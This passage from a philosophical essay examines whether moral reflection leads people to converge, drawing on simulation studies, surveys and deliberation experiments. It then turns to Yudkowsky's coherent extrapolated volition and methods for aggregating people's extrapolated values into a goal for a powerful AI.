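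Many Kantians and contractualists would not recognise the revised versions of their theories. Even if Ana and Ben both accepted the combined theory, they would need to know which principles make things go best. Given her weights, Ana would say a clinic should put severe pain first, while Ben would often put a larger number of mild pains ahead of it. The theory takes a ranking of outcomes as an input, so it can't produce agreement on the ranking. Parfit could reply that there are facts about which outcomes are better, but that assumes the existence of moral facts, which his argument was meant to defend against the evidence of disagreement.

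Parfit also predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This is the claim that matters for Ana and Ben, but agreement between three theories is only indirect evidence for it.

### Different starting values

The constructivist Sharon Street denies that reflection has to lead people to the same values. On her view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values they start with. Reflection can make those values consistent and better informed, but it can't replace them with somebody else's. If an emperor cared only about making others suffer, and his values were perfectly coherent, they would give him no reason to stop.

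Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, which suggests that some preferences are mistaken whatever else a person wants. Street replied in 2009 that the man seems irrational mainly because people haven't imagined him in enough detail.

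The details of the case matter. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post answering Street, discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he booked for that day. Street argues that in this version the man's earlier and later selves are effectively at war. He then looks less like one person with an odd preference than like two people with opposed interests. If he instead stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday, it would be unclear whether what he felt was really agony.

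Such cases count against the claim that *every possible* rational agent would converge. They are little evidence about actual people, since nobody is known to be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Human beings share an evolutionary history, and nearly all of them dislike pain, love their children and resent cheats. Ana and Ben could therefore reach the same weights even if Street is right, because they began with much the same values. Charles Darwin remarked that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist would want to say that these women were wrong, but someone asking only whether human reflection converges can ignore the example.

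Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a related objection to reflective equilibrium in 2010. They granted, for the sake of argument, that each person's reflection has a single end point, but argued that people who start with different judgements may still reach different end points. They suggested that people who follow a good method of inquiry impeccably should converge. Smith endorses the objection and distinguishes two cases. If two people start with the same judgements but disagree about what coherence requires, at least one of them has made an error. If they start with different judgements and reason equally well, both are justified by the method's standard, even when one of them began with a monstrous judgement.

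Kelly and McGrath considered requiring people to start only from judgements they are justified in holding. Smith would admit a confident judgement only if it reflects Enlightenment values such as freedom, equality and respect, which he thinks his argument about agency supports. Either rule could exclude the bigot's judgements, but much of the agreement would then come from restricting the starting judgements, as it did under Rawls's 1951 definition of a considered judgement, which excluded anything competent judges disputed.

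### Ten people and sixteen kinds of lie

People can reach different views even without the different starting points that Kelly and McGrath blamed. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates groups of ten people who each try to bring a rule into line with their intuitions about cases. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions. A rule consists of a central example and a tolerance, the proportion of answers on which another case may differ from the example and still fall under the rule.

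For instance, suppose that Ana and her friends classify lies by four questions. Does the lie spare someone pain? Is it about something trivial? Would the listener approve on finding out? Does the liar gain nothing by it? Everyone starts with the same example of a permissible lie, telling a host that dinner was delicious in the hope of another invitation. The answers for this lie are yes, yes, yes and no, abbreviated YYYN. The tolerance is 0.25, so a permissible lie may differ from this one on at most one of the four answers.

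They then consider telling a friend that they are busy on her birthday because they are planning a surprise party. This lie spares nobody pain, is trivial, would have the friend's approval and gains the liar nothing, so it is NYYY. It differs from the example on two answers, and the rule forbids it, but it seems fine to everyone. The model provides four ways to handle such a conflict:

- Change the central example as little as possible, so that the rule fits the intuition.
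- Change the tolerance.
- Suppress the intuition and follow the rule.
- Postpone the case. When the person returns to it, she no longer has the intuition and follows whatever rule she has by then.

If no other case provokes an intuition, the friends will end up with these rules:

| Response to the surprise-party lie | Central example | Answers that may differ | Kinds of lie permitted, out of 16 |
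|---|---|---|---|
| Change the fourth answer of the example | YYYY | 1 | 5 |
| Change the first answer of the example | NYYN | 1 | 5 |
| Raise the tolerance | YYYN | 2 | 11 |
| Suppress the intuition, or postpone the case | YYYN | 1 | 5 |

One conflict has turned a shared rule into four different ones, although everybody had the same intuition and applied the method correctly.

The simulations mostly compared people who favour changing the example, people who favour changing the tolerance and people who choose among the four responses at random. When the ten people in a group started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different end points on average. The best average result for groups with different starting rules was worse than the worst for groups with a shared rule. A shared starting rule didn't guarantee convergence, though. There were more end points when more cases came with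 intuitions, because each intuition can create a conflict that people can resolve differently.

People who changed their tolerance agreed more often than people who changed the example, because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. But if people in the first group started with a low tolerance and saw several cases in a row that seemed wrong, they could end up accepting nothing, not even their own central example.

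The groups did well only when their members shared almost everything: the starting rule, the favoured ways of handling conflicts, the proportion of cases with intuitions, the order of cases and a ranking of which features matter most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it implausible that real people would share this much. They also tested intuitions that follow a pattern, for example that a lie seems acceptable only if the last answer is yes. The pattern helped when at most about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions, and made no noticeable difference when more did.

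The model probably exaggerates divergence in one respect. A simulated person can never reclassify a case, so an early accident constrains everything that follows. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that each person finishes, and they argue that real people, who lack such advantages, won't converge more easily. That is a fair argument about whether one person reaches an equilibrium, but two people who can reopen old cases might discover that they classified some of them differently and correct for it. The paper acknowledges that the choices that guarantee an end point for each person can make a shared one less likely.

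### Twenty-six thousand simulated starts

Freivogel used the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model of reflective equilibrium to examine the same worry. The computer generated 13,000 sets of arguments about seven contentless sentences, and two random sets of initial commitments for each set of arguments, making 26,000 starting positions. He counted only full equilibria, in which the theory implies exactly what the person accepts.

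Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those, or 77%, led to only one. The other 3,181 led to several because the model breaks ties at random. Even when both people in a pair had a single end point, they seldom had the same one. This happened in 648 of 2,444 such pairs, or 27%.

Freivogel then asked whether people's views moved closer together. Two people's views are *compatible* if one could combine them without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. The compatible pairs stayed compatible in 83% of cases, and 27% of the incompatible pairs became compatible.

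Some of that increase comes from people resolving contradictions in their own views. A person whose initial commitments contradict each other is incompatible with everyone, and many of the random starts were like this. A full equilibrium contains no such contradictions, so the share of compatible pairs could rise without people's views moving any closer together.

The study's measure of similarity avoids this problem. It subtracts 2 points for each sentence that one person accepts and the other denies, and 1 point for each sentence on which only one of them has a view, then rescales the total so that identical views score 1. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. With seven sentences, a pair can lose at most 14 points, so this rise equals about 1.5 points, less than the 2 points subtracted for a single contradiction. Two people who took a side on every sentence by tossing a coin would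 score 0.5 on average.

The size of the increase depends on how much weight the model gives to account, systematicity (which favours simple theories) and faithfulness to the initial commitments.

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Compatible pairs, start → end | Average similarity, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 |
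| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 13% → 30% | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 |

Freivogel thinks systematicity explains the agreement, because it leaves fewer attractive theories to choose from. The table is consistent with that, but faithfulness also seems to matter. Two of the settings give systematicity a weight of 0.20, and similarity rises by 0.06 when faithfulness has a weight of 0.10 but by only 0.01 when it has 0.25. So people agree more if they care about simplicity and are willing to give up what they first believed. Someone who doubts that morality is simple has no reason to think this brings them closer to the truth.

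### Does anything go?

Critics sometimes claim that reflective equilibrium could justify practically any view. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and, for each set, started the model from every combination of views that didn't include both a sentence and its negation. A person can accept, deny or have no view on each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points, excluding the one with no views at all, or 65,580 across all 30 sets.

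In a typical set of arguments, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ones, so reflection eliminated most combinations of views. It didn't eliminate any individual view, since in all 30 sets every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and denied in at least one other.

Extreme disagreement was much rarer among people who started from the same place. Only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to several equilibria such that every sentence was accepted in at least one and denied in at least one other. Extreme disagreement therefore came almost entirely from different starting points.

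Freivogel replies that real people wouldn't stop there. If Ana and Ben found they had reached opposite conclusions, each would have reason to suspect that something had gone wrong and reconsider. That seems right, but the simulated people never meet, so the study can't show whether reconsidering would lead them to agree or entrench their disagreement. He also expects realistic topics to have many more end points. One detailed application of the method to the precautionary principle involves over a hundred elements, which would allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ positions.

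### How both studies can be right

Baumgaertner and Lassiter count distinct end points, while Freivogel also measures how far apart the end points are. Counting and measuring distance can give quite different impressions of the same group. Suppose ten people start with weights for a severe pain spread between 20 and 300, and after reflection hold the ten whole numbers from 96 to 105, with moderate and mild pains at 10 and 1. There are still ten end points, so a count shows no convergence. But all ten people now agree that the clinic's first programme, which relieves three severe pains, is better.

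The example about lies shows the opposite problem, where agreement looks more substantial than it is. Any two of the four final rules give the same verdict on 10 of the 16 kinds of lie, but two rules with the same tolerance of 0.25 and randomly chosen examples would agree on about nine.

The studies also start people in different positions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter give most of their groups a shared rule, so reflection can only preserve agreement or destroy it. Freivogel's pairs start with random commitments, which leaves plenty of room for agreement to increase. But the two people in each pair share the same sentences, the same valid arguments and the same weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness. Each can also survey every possible theory at once, instead of meeting cases one by one in an order that might lead them to different views.

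Together, the studies suggest that reflection is unlikely to produce exact agreement but might modestly reduce disagreement. In a passage that Freivogel quotes, the philosopher Michael DePaul similarly thought that wide reflective equilibrium might lead people towards greater agreement but would probably leave a small number of significantly different moral views.

### Disagreement among philosophers

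Philosophers are an obvious group to check because they think about moral questions for a living. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which invited 7,685 philosophers and received 1,785 responses. About 63% accepted or leaned towards diverting a trolley to save five people, killing one, and 13% were against it. About 22% would push a man off a footbridge to save five, and 56% would not. On moral theory, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, and respondents could choose more than one.

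These figures show that years of professional reflection don't produce agreement on basic moral theory. They are weaker evidence about whether ideal reflection would. Philosophers know only some of the relevant facts, and the order in which they see trolley cases affects their verdicts, so some of their disagreement may be noise. Their profession also rewards people for defending positions that others reject. And if Parfit was right, the theories they disagree about would converge if they were improved.

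Respondents to the survey agreed more on practical questions. About 82% thought first-trimester abortion is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 75% thought capital punishment is impermissible. This isn't clear evidence of convergence, because academic philosophers have similar educations and mostly similar politics. A survey at one time can't show whether reflection brought people together or they agreed before they began. To find out, one would have to follow students for years and see whether their views moved closer.

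### Arguments and time to think

An experiment, unlike a survey, can vary how much people reflect. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene did this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, in secret and with contraception. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which were not a risk here. The weak one was that the act would put more love into the world.

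When participants had to answer immediately, which argument they had read made little difference. When they had to think for two minutes first, those who had read the strong argument were more accepting than those who had read the weak one. This is a good sign that participants were responding to reasons, because social pressure or a wish to please the experimenter should have affected both groups equally.

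But people can respond to good arguments without converging. Each participant read only one argument, and it always supported the same conclusion. If half of them had read an equally strong argument against the siblings, two minutes of thought might have moved the two halves further apart. The experiment supports the claim that reflection makes people more sensitive to the quality of an argument, which is necessary for convergence by reasons, but it didn't test whether the best arguments all support the same conclusion.

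### Agreeing about what the question is

In a deliberative poll, a roughly representative group of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean analysed data from several such polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013).

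They looked for a structure called single-peakedness. A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Suppose a clinic could spend a small, medium or large share of its budget on severe pain. If Ana prefers large to medium to small, and Ben prefers small to medium to large, their preferences are single-peaked because both fit a line running from small to large, even though they want opposite things. If Cara prefers large to small to medium, perhaps because she thinks a half-hearted effort would be wasted, her preferences don't fit that line.

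After deliberation, people's preferences were closer to being single-peaked, meaning that more people ranked the options in a way that fit a shared dimension. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. But people did not generally agree more about which option was best.

This resembles the result of applying Smith's argument to Ana and Ben, who could agree on which considerations count and still weigh them differently. The comparison is limited, because the polls concerned public policy and lasted only a few days, and many of the changes probably came from learning facts.

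### Asking which value is wiser

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman looked for another kind of agreement, about which values are wiser. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. It tried to elicit what each person would pay attention to when making a good choice in that situation, rather than slogans, and summarised this as a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The resulting *moral graph* links each value to the values they judged wiser for the same kind of situation.

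About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. These results show that people can accept a procedure on topics that usually divide them, but they may still hold different values, just as the loser of an election can think the count was fair.

The judgements of wisdom are more relevant to extrapolation, because they are about improvements to a person's values. If people with opposed politics agree on which changes are improvements, they have some basis for agreeing on where reflection should lead. But participants judged short descriptions that a language model had helped to write, and a warm, general description may appeal to people who would disagree about particular cases. Ana and Ben could both think it wise to attend to the person who is suffering most, and still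 disagree about whether one severe pain outweighs 40 mild ones.

### Reasons and social pressure

When people agree after talking, they may have been persuaded by the arguments or may have wanted to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judging the lengths of lines went along with a unanimous and obviously wrong majority about a third of the time. People have less to check their answers against on moral questions, so conformity could easily matter at least as much there.

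Comparing groups that deliberate separately is one way to tell whether people converge because of pressure to conform or because of good reasons. If Ana's group begins with an average weight of 200 for a severe pain and Ben's with 30, pressure to conform would pull each group's members towards their own average. Good reasons available to everyone should pull both groups towards the same figure.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes an experiment in which David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. Discussion made members of the same group more alike, so someone who observed a single group would have reported convergence. But it also made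 the liberals more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart.

That result doesn't prove that pressure was the cause. A group of liberals will mostly think of arguments for liberal positions, and its members might respond reasonably to the arguments they hear. Groups that hear different arguments can therefore move apart without pressure. The deliberative polls are designed to prevent this by mixing people and supplying both sides' arguments, and in them agreement neither collapsed nor generally increased.

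Researchers could further separate the causes of agreement by showing some participants only the arguments, without saying how many people accept them, and others only the majority's view. They could also ask everyone again in private some months later. Agreement caused by the arguments should appear in the first group and persist in the later private answers.

The simulations give another reason to look for social causes. Because the isolated people in them agree so rarely, Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach shared views through interaction. They mention courts that follow precedent, publications that frame a debate, and teachers who tell students which analysis of a thought experiment most philosophers accept. A profession could come to share a verdict because of which case somebody happened to publish first. Its agreement would then be poor evidence that equally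 careful thinkers would have reached the same verdict in isolation.

Agreement with a social origin can still have value. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, distinguishes how a belief arose from whether it is justified. Someone may have learned a principle of justice from the institutions she grew up with and still find that it holds up when she tests it against everything else she believes. Rawls relied on a similar idea in his later work. He no longer expected citizens of a free society to share a complete moral outlook, but hoped that a religious believer, a utilitarian and a Kantian could each endorse the same political principles for their own reasons.

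Lohse adapts the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model to ask when this would happen. Rawls assumed that each person's wider outlook must support the shared principles, not merely be compatible with them. The simulations fit that assumption, though Lohse treats them as a benchmark because they are so idealised. Rawls's requirement is demanding but easier to meet than complete agreement. For example, Ana and Ben might both support a rule that a clinic treats severe pain before mild pain when equal numbers of people have each, Ana because she thinks severe pain is 300 times as bad and Ben because he thinks it is 20 times as bad.

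## Combining extrapolated values in coherent extrapolated volition

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what each living person would want on reflection, and act where enough of those wishes agree. CEV relies on partial agreement, like Ana and Ben's about treating severe pain first.

### A goal for a very powerful AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considers what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He objects to the obvious approach of writing down some good moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and an AI with ten principles would disregard everything else that people care about. If its only principle were to protect people, it might keep them safe by taking away their liberty.

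The principles could also be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to seek glorious deaths in battle. They would impose their mistake on everyone after them, and people today may be making mistakes just as bad. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that even the Greeks could have used safely.

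He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda members building one, and asks what advice he could give them that he would accept from them in return. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but each could advise the other to consult a wiser version of himself and to include everyone else. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass but agree on how to measure it. The comparison is imperfect because an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, while two people's idealised wishes may differ.

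### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

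So far this resembles Railton's example of Lonnie and the milk. But Yudkowsky extrapolates in four directions, and only the first is about facts:

- Knowing more, as when Fred learns what is in the boxes.
- Thinking faster, which also covers thinking more cleverly. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- Being "more the people we wished we were". Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.
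- Having "grown up farther together". The extrapolation includes people's influence on each other, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The last direction makes any agreement harder to interpret, because the extrapolated Ana and Ben might have persuaded each other or merely conformed. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolation exclude social influences that people wouldn't want included, but people would first have to recognise those influences.

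Yudkowsky uses three terms to describe how far to trust an extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible, like the advice of Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self. *Spread* is unpredictability. Ana's idealised weight for severe pain shows spread because it could be 100 or 20. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in Ana's three original judgements about pain, or in someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one.

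The wishes of our remote future selves should carry more weight as reasons against an action than as reasons for one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

He wouldn't let people treat each other this way. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too inclined to interfere.

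### Acting where wishes agree

"Extrapolated" describes what the AI does with each person's wishes, and "coherent" mainly concerns how it combines them. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and few others strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, and Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but if influence were numbers multiplied by strength, the minority's preference would have to be six times as strong to cancel the majority's. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards one particular future.

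Where people's wishes conflict, the AI should leave the options open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

Yudkowsky applies the same rule to a single person. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him denying that "coherent" means a person's extrapolated volition must be coherent. He says an AI should act only on the coherent parts, and keep acceptable options open where the person's reflection could end in several places. An AI serving Ana could therefore relieve one severe pain before 15 mild ones, but shouldn't choose for her between one severe pain and 50 mild ones.

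CEV therefore needs people's reflection to converge somewhat, but not completely. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in this sense. According to the Arbital account, a total failure to find agreement would be a sign that the programmers had defined volition badly, because there must be *some* way to help a large group, such as feeding those who are starving.

Yudkowsky expects agreement partly because hostile wishes cancel out. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians oppose those of Palestinians who hate Israelis, while Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's love for everyone adds up. But hostility and indifference can also add up when the victims' wishes aren't counted. If most people don't care about animals, for example, the animals' own wishes aren't included to offset that indifference.

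Leaving options open is also not always possible. Ana's idealised weights are 300, 10 and 1, so she prefers the clinic's first programme by 900 to 490. Ben's are 20, 5 and 1, so he prefers the second by 135 to 60. Both think either programme is much better than none, so their agreement rules out doing nothing but doesn't decide between the two. Arbital suggests that two people who want different juices could find one that the first person likes and the other can tolerate, and toss a coin over who wins. The coin toss is fair, but it doesn't account for how much each person cares.

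Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days of writing it. He had been describing both a way to find out what people want and a pleasant world for them to live in. He decided that CEV should only be an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for finding out which procedure people would want to replace it. On this view, CEV might be replaced with a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all, depending on humanity's extrapolated wishes. He also worried that his rules about agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

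### Who reflects, and who has to agree

A related LessWrong article lists reflective equilibrium among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition. Both start from what people already think, and in both, standards can be revised along with judgements, but they differ in who does the revising.

| | Reflective equilibrium | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Who reflects | The actual person | A model of each living person, which an AI extrapolates |
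| What changes | Judgements, principles and, in the wide version, background theories | Knowledge, reasoning, character, social influences and the rules of extrapolation |
| Must the actual person endorse the result? | Yes, since she makes each revision | No, and she may not understand it |
| What the result is for | Describing an outlook or deciding what to believe | Deciding what a very powerful AI should do |

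Ana's endorsement matters most. In reflective equilibrium, she can see that a principle has led her to an absurd conclusion and go back, but under CEV she has to rely on the AI's prediction that she would approve if she understood. If that prediction is wrong, she might not be able to tell the result from a wise wish that is far from her current views.

Yudkowsky didn't think people should defer to CEV in their own moral thinking. He wrote in 2004 that it has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He preferred that the AI not share its reasoning, so that people would keep inventing their own philosophies. In the later theory that the LessWrong article sets out, one person's extrapolated volition has a larger role, because her word "right" refers to what extrapolating her present mind would give. A pill that made Ana want to kill people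 would therefore not make killing right. This theory still needs a reason for choosing one idealisation over another.

*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* would give each person an AI assistant that learns from her choices and points out conflicts between them. Two assistants might also debate in front of her, but she herself would decide which of her intuitions are values and which are biases. The essay is pessimistic about combining everyone's wishes into one goal for one AI, and instead proposes many AIs, each trained on one person's equilibrium, that keep each other in check. This avoids choosing a formula in advance, but Ana, Ben and their assistants would still have to agree on one budget for the clinic.

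### Adding people's values

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine people's preferences is to add them up. The conditions concern preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, which everyone accepts:

- Each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so a utility function can represent them.
- The group's preferences meet the same four conditions.
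- If every person finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant that makes no difference:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the group also prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. None of the theorem's conditions mentions addition, but anyone who rejects weighted sums has to reject at least one of them. Diamond's coin-toss example challenges the second condition. If a group cares about giving two patients a fair chance at a kidney as well as about who gets it, the group's preferences can violate independence even when each person's do not.

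The requirement that everyone accept the same probabilities fits extrapolated people better than actual ones, since knowing more should remove many factual disagreements.

But the theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. Ana prefers the clinic's first programme by 410 on her scale, and Ben prefers the second by 75 on his. The second wins if Ben's weight is more than about 5.5 times Ana's. Their choices can't show whether it should be, because a person's choices don't determine the size of the unit on their scale. The choice of unit was already a problem when Ana averaged two of her own weightings, and now it determines how much each *person* counts.

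One could give everyone's utilities the same range, as Lockhart suggested for moral theories. This would treat someone who barely cares about any of the options as if she cared as much as someone whose life depends on them. One could also try to measure how strongly people feel, but a calm person may hold a moral conviction as firmly as an excitable one. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in each other's place. Like Hare's argument, this requires Ana to put Ben's preferences and her own on one scale.

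### Bargaining and voting

Bargaining can avoid the comparison between people's units. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains:

(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

Here d_A and d_B are what Ana and Ben would get without a deal. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

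If the clinic would fund nothing without a deal, the first programme scores 900 × 60 = 54,000 and the second scores 490 × 135 = 66,150. A lottery that gives the first programme a 30% chance scores higher than either, at about 69,000. But if the clinic would otherwise fund the first programme, any chance of the second makes Ana worse off, so she has no reason to make a deal. The outcome therefore depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

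The account on Arbital uses a related idea, the parliamentary model, which Bostrom devised for a person who is uncertain between moral theories. Each theory gets delegates, who can concentrate their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. If extrapolated people did the same, a vegan minority could protect animals by concentrating its influence on that issue, since few others would strongly want to hurt animals in a world of plenty.

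However, in Bostrom's original version, each party has a chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note accepting Thomas Cederborg's objection that this gives enormous power to people who want to harm others. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and an ordinary person values heaven at +1, getting nothing at 0 and hell at −100. Even if all the other possible dictators would create heaven, her expected value without a deal is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is worse than getting nothing, so she would accept a deal in which the 1% take everything.

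Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. A starting point where nobody can create a hell would remove the threat, but someone would have to choose it before the bargaining began.

### When the weights vary between options

Ana might have a clear view about one option and a muddled view about another. We could give her view less weight only where it is muddled, but Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that adjustments of this sort can have a strange result. They combine moral theories rather than people's volitions, though they treat a theory's weight as the share of people who support it.

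In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, scores them 4 and 3, so both theories rank the left room higher. Act utilitarianism has an initial weight of 0.6 and the two-level theory 0.4.

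The robot has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever its score depends on calculation, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For the left room, both scores depend on calculation, so rescaling returns the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the two-level theory uses a simple rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight. The weights become 0.13 and 0.87, and the room scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore goes right, even though the left room scores higher under both theories.

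Combining moral theories with weights that differ between options can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too. A weighted sum never violates it when each theory's weight is the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can arise in any method that meets two conditions. First, the context can shift the weights on each option to any positive values. Second, whenever at least one theory's score for option A is higher than at least one theory's score for option B, some set of weights puts A ahead of B.

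Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups can reverse when the groups are combined. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a lower percentage of female applicants than male applicants overall, but a higher percentage in four of the six largest departments. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil therefore think the violation need not be a problem. The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it doesn't justify the robot's choice. Doubt about the left room's scores is a reason to be less sure of them, but it isn't a reason to give more influence there to the theory that uses smaller numbers.

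CEV could have the same problem if an AI discounted each person's muddled wishes separately for each option. The AI might then reject an option that everyone prefers.

### Whose values count

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volitions of everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not those of animals, aliens or the dead. He reasons that if animals should be included, extrapolating people's volitions will lead to their inclusion. Including them from the start could make a mistake permanent, and extrapolated animals might want very strange things.

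The same reasoning seems to support extrapolating only the programmers, who could also decide, once extrapolated, to include everyone else. Arbital's answer is mainly political. Living people can object, withdraw their support or fight over the AI, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary rivals could agree on without long negotiations.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that this boundary stands out so clearly. Others could propose weighting people by their current influence, or including everyone who has ever lived. Equal shares would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators involved. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. This seems right, so a fair weighting may differ from one that prevents conflict.

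In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also asked whether the people to extrapolate should include foetuses or patients in a vegetative state, and said that a procedure that starts only from humans might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. Some philosophers would include all sentient beings from the start, because otherwise how well animals fare depends entirely on how much humans would care about them.

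### Cruel and selfish values

Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation, and that the other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing. He still refused to add a bill of rights. He expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thought that programmers who decide the outcome have taken over the world, so they could only decline to run the AI.

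Arbital's later procedure has more safeguards:

1. Extrapolate everyone, and separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project.
2. Act on everyone's combined volition if the contributors' volition approves it.
3. If not, extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. Ask for the contributors' approval again.
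4. If they still reject the result, shut down.

The contributors can only approve or reject the outcome, so they can't adjust it to suit themselves. The exclusion in the third step is meant to be fair because anyone who thinks it acceptable to disregard others has no grounds to complain about being disregarded. But it removes some people's values by design, which Yudkowsky was unwilling to do in 2004.

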